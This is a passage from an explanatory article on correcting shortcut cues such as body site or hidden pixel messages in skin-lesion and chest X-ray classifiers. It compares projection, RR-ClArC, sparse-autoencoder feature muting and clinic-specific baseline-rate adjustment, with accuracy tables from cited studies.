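where c is the average of a · h over pictures without the cue. Suppose h for "face" is (0.6, 0.8), a facial picture has activations (2, 1), and c is 0.5. Then a · h = 2, so λ = 1.5 and the corrected activations are (1.1, −0.2). Along h, the picture now looks like an average non-facial one. This projection requires no training. A related method, RR-ClArC, trains the later layers further and penalises any response of the output to movement along h.

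Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), tested both on a truly diffuse cue. They hid a text message, almost invisible to people, in the least significant bits of the pixel values of ISIC 2019 images from one class. Each cell below gives accuracy on normal images, then on images that all contain the message.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
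| None | 76.2%, 34.9% | 81.8%, 56.8% | 84.2%, 62.9% |
| Pixel penalty | 76.7%, 42.8% | 78.7%, 61.1% | 83.1%, 68.7% |
| Projection | 75.1%, 49.0% | 60.8%, 59.9% | 19.7%, 29.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3%, 57.0% | 78.5%, 71.2% | 78.7%, 75.6% |

The pixel penalty, with masks covering the whole picture, recovered 4 to 8 points on images with the message. RR-ClArC recovered 13 to 22 points on those images but lost 2 to 6 points on normal images. Projection ruined one network.

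How the direction is computed also matters. In the VGG-16 network, the direction computed as the difference between averages had a similarity above 0.9 to the real effect of adding a cue, where 1 is a perfect match. Directions from regression, including the ridge regression that Janizek and colleagues used for concept ranking, had similarities below 0.6.

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison with chest X-rays, brightening 10% of those that showed an enlarged heart. For a ResNet50 network, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on brightened X-rays from 44% to 79%, with no loss on normal ones. For a vision transformer, it raised accuracy only from 25% to 31%, although a concept vector could pick out the brightened X-rays perfectly. Success on older convolutional networks therefore doesn't reliably predict success on a transformer.

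### Muting single features

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues tried to separate the unwanted cue from useful evidence more cleanly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the classifier's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. The team measured how strongly each feature correlated with the presence of the cue, set the top 1% to zero, and converted the list back into activations, without changing the classifier's weights.

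The correction was tested on ISIC, where many benign pictures contain coloured patches, and on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. It used 200 labelled pictures from each of four groups. The table gives accuracy for the worst-affected group, which for ISIC is malignant lesions with patches.

| Pictures and network | Uncorrected | Muted features | Retrained on balanced groups |
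|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.8% | 58.1% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 50.3% | 72.1% |

On Waterbirds, the closer comparison for background skin, muting beat balancing in one network and did much worse than balancing in the other. Muting held up better when labels were scarce. With ResNet50 on ISIC, it reached 74.3% using 50 labelled pictures, all of benign lesions.

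Using only benign lesions could especially help with body site. When every labelled picture is benign, a feature can't correlate with "face" merely because it indicates cancer, though it could still correlate with age or sun damage. A body site may also involve many features, such as pores, hair and creases, so muting 1% of the list might miss most of them.

### What disappears along with body site

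Removing a cue from the features can also remove valid evidence that overlaps with it, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. In the example above, the correction lowered the first activation from 2 to 1.1. If that activation also helped the network recognise a melanoma's irregular colour, the correction removed some of that evidence too.

Pictures of faces differ from pictures of backs in many ways, whereas a hidden message can be added to a picture without changing anything else. If the facial pictures come from older patients with more sun damage, the difference between the averages includes age and sun damage, and the correction will weaken both. Matching the pictures on age, hospital and diagnosis before computing h would reduce this problem, but it can't separate body site from the pores and pigment patterns that reveal it.

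One refinement corrects only the pictures that appear to contain the cue. For ResNet50 and the brightened X-rays, this raised accuracy on normal pictures from 72% to 81%, with no loss on brightened ones. It would be less useful for body site, because every facial picture contains the cue, so the correction would still damage predictions for the patients it was meant to protect.

A correction can also be both too weak and too broad. In the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, for example, a non-linear probe could still predict a patient's sex after linear removal of that information. After any correction, a developer should therefore repeat the background swaps and recheck sensitivity at each site.

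Even a perfect correction lowers overall performance when the association between body site and diagnosis is real. In the audit example with two invented classifiers, removing site from the one that used it would lower the pooled AUC from 0.85 to 0.80 but nearly double sensitivity on the face. The correction would look like a mistake if judged only by pooled AUC.

### Supplying the site openly

The alternative is to keep body site but take its effect on the baseline risk out of the network's weights. The developer trains the network on data balanced across sites, so that its score doesn't include the differences in melanoma rates. The clinic then adds its own rate for the recorded site:

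adjusted logit = image logit + ln(odds at this site in the clinic) − ln(odds in the training data)

Suppose half the training lesions at every site are melanomas, so the last term is 0, and the network gives a facial lesion an 80% probability of melanoma, or odds of 4 to 1. If 5% of facial lesions at the clinic are melanomas, the adjusted odds are 4 to 19, or 17%. At a clinic where the rate is 20%, the adjusted odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. Moving from one clinic to the other means changing one number, whereas a network that has learned the 5% rate would need retraining or one of the corrections above.

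This approach also preserves the medical use of site, since the network can still interpret pigment patterns differently on a face and on a back. It assumes that lesions with the same diagnosis at the same site look much the same in the clinic as in the training data. A different camera or mix of melanoma types could make that assumption false, and adjusting the rate wouldn't fix that.

The adjustment also requires reliable local rates. A clinic that has seen three melanomas on the soles can't estimate the rate for that site well, and might do better to use a rate from similar clinics or apply only part of the adjustment. Because the adjustment is separate from the image score, a doctor can see how much it changed the result and leave it out for a patient whose risk is unusual.
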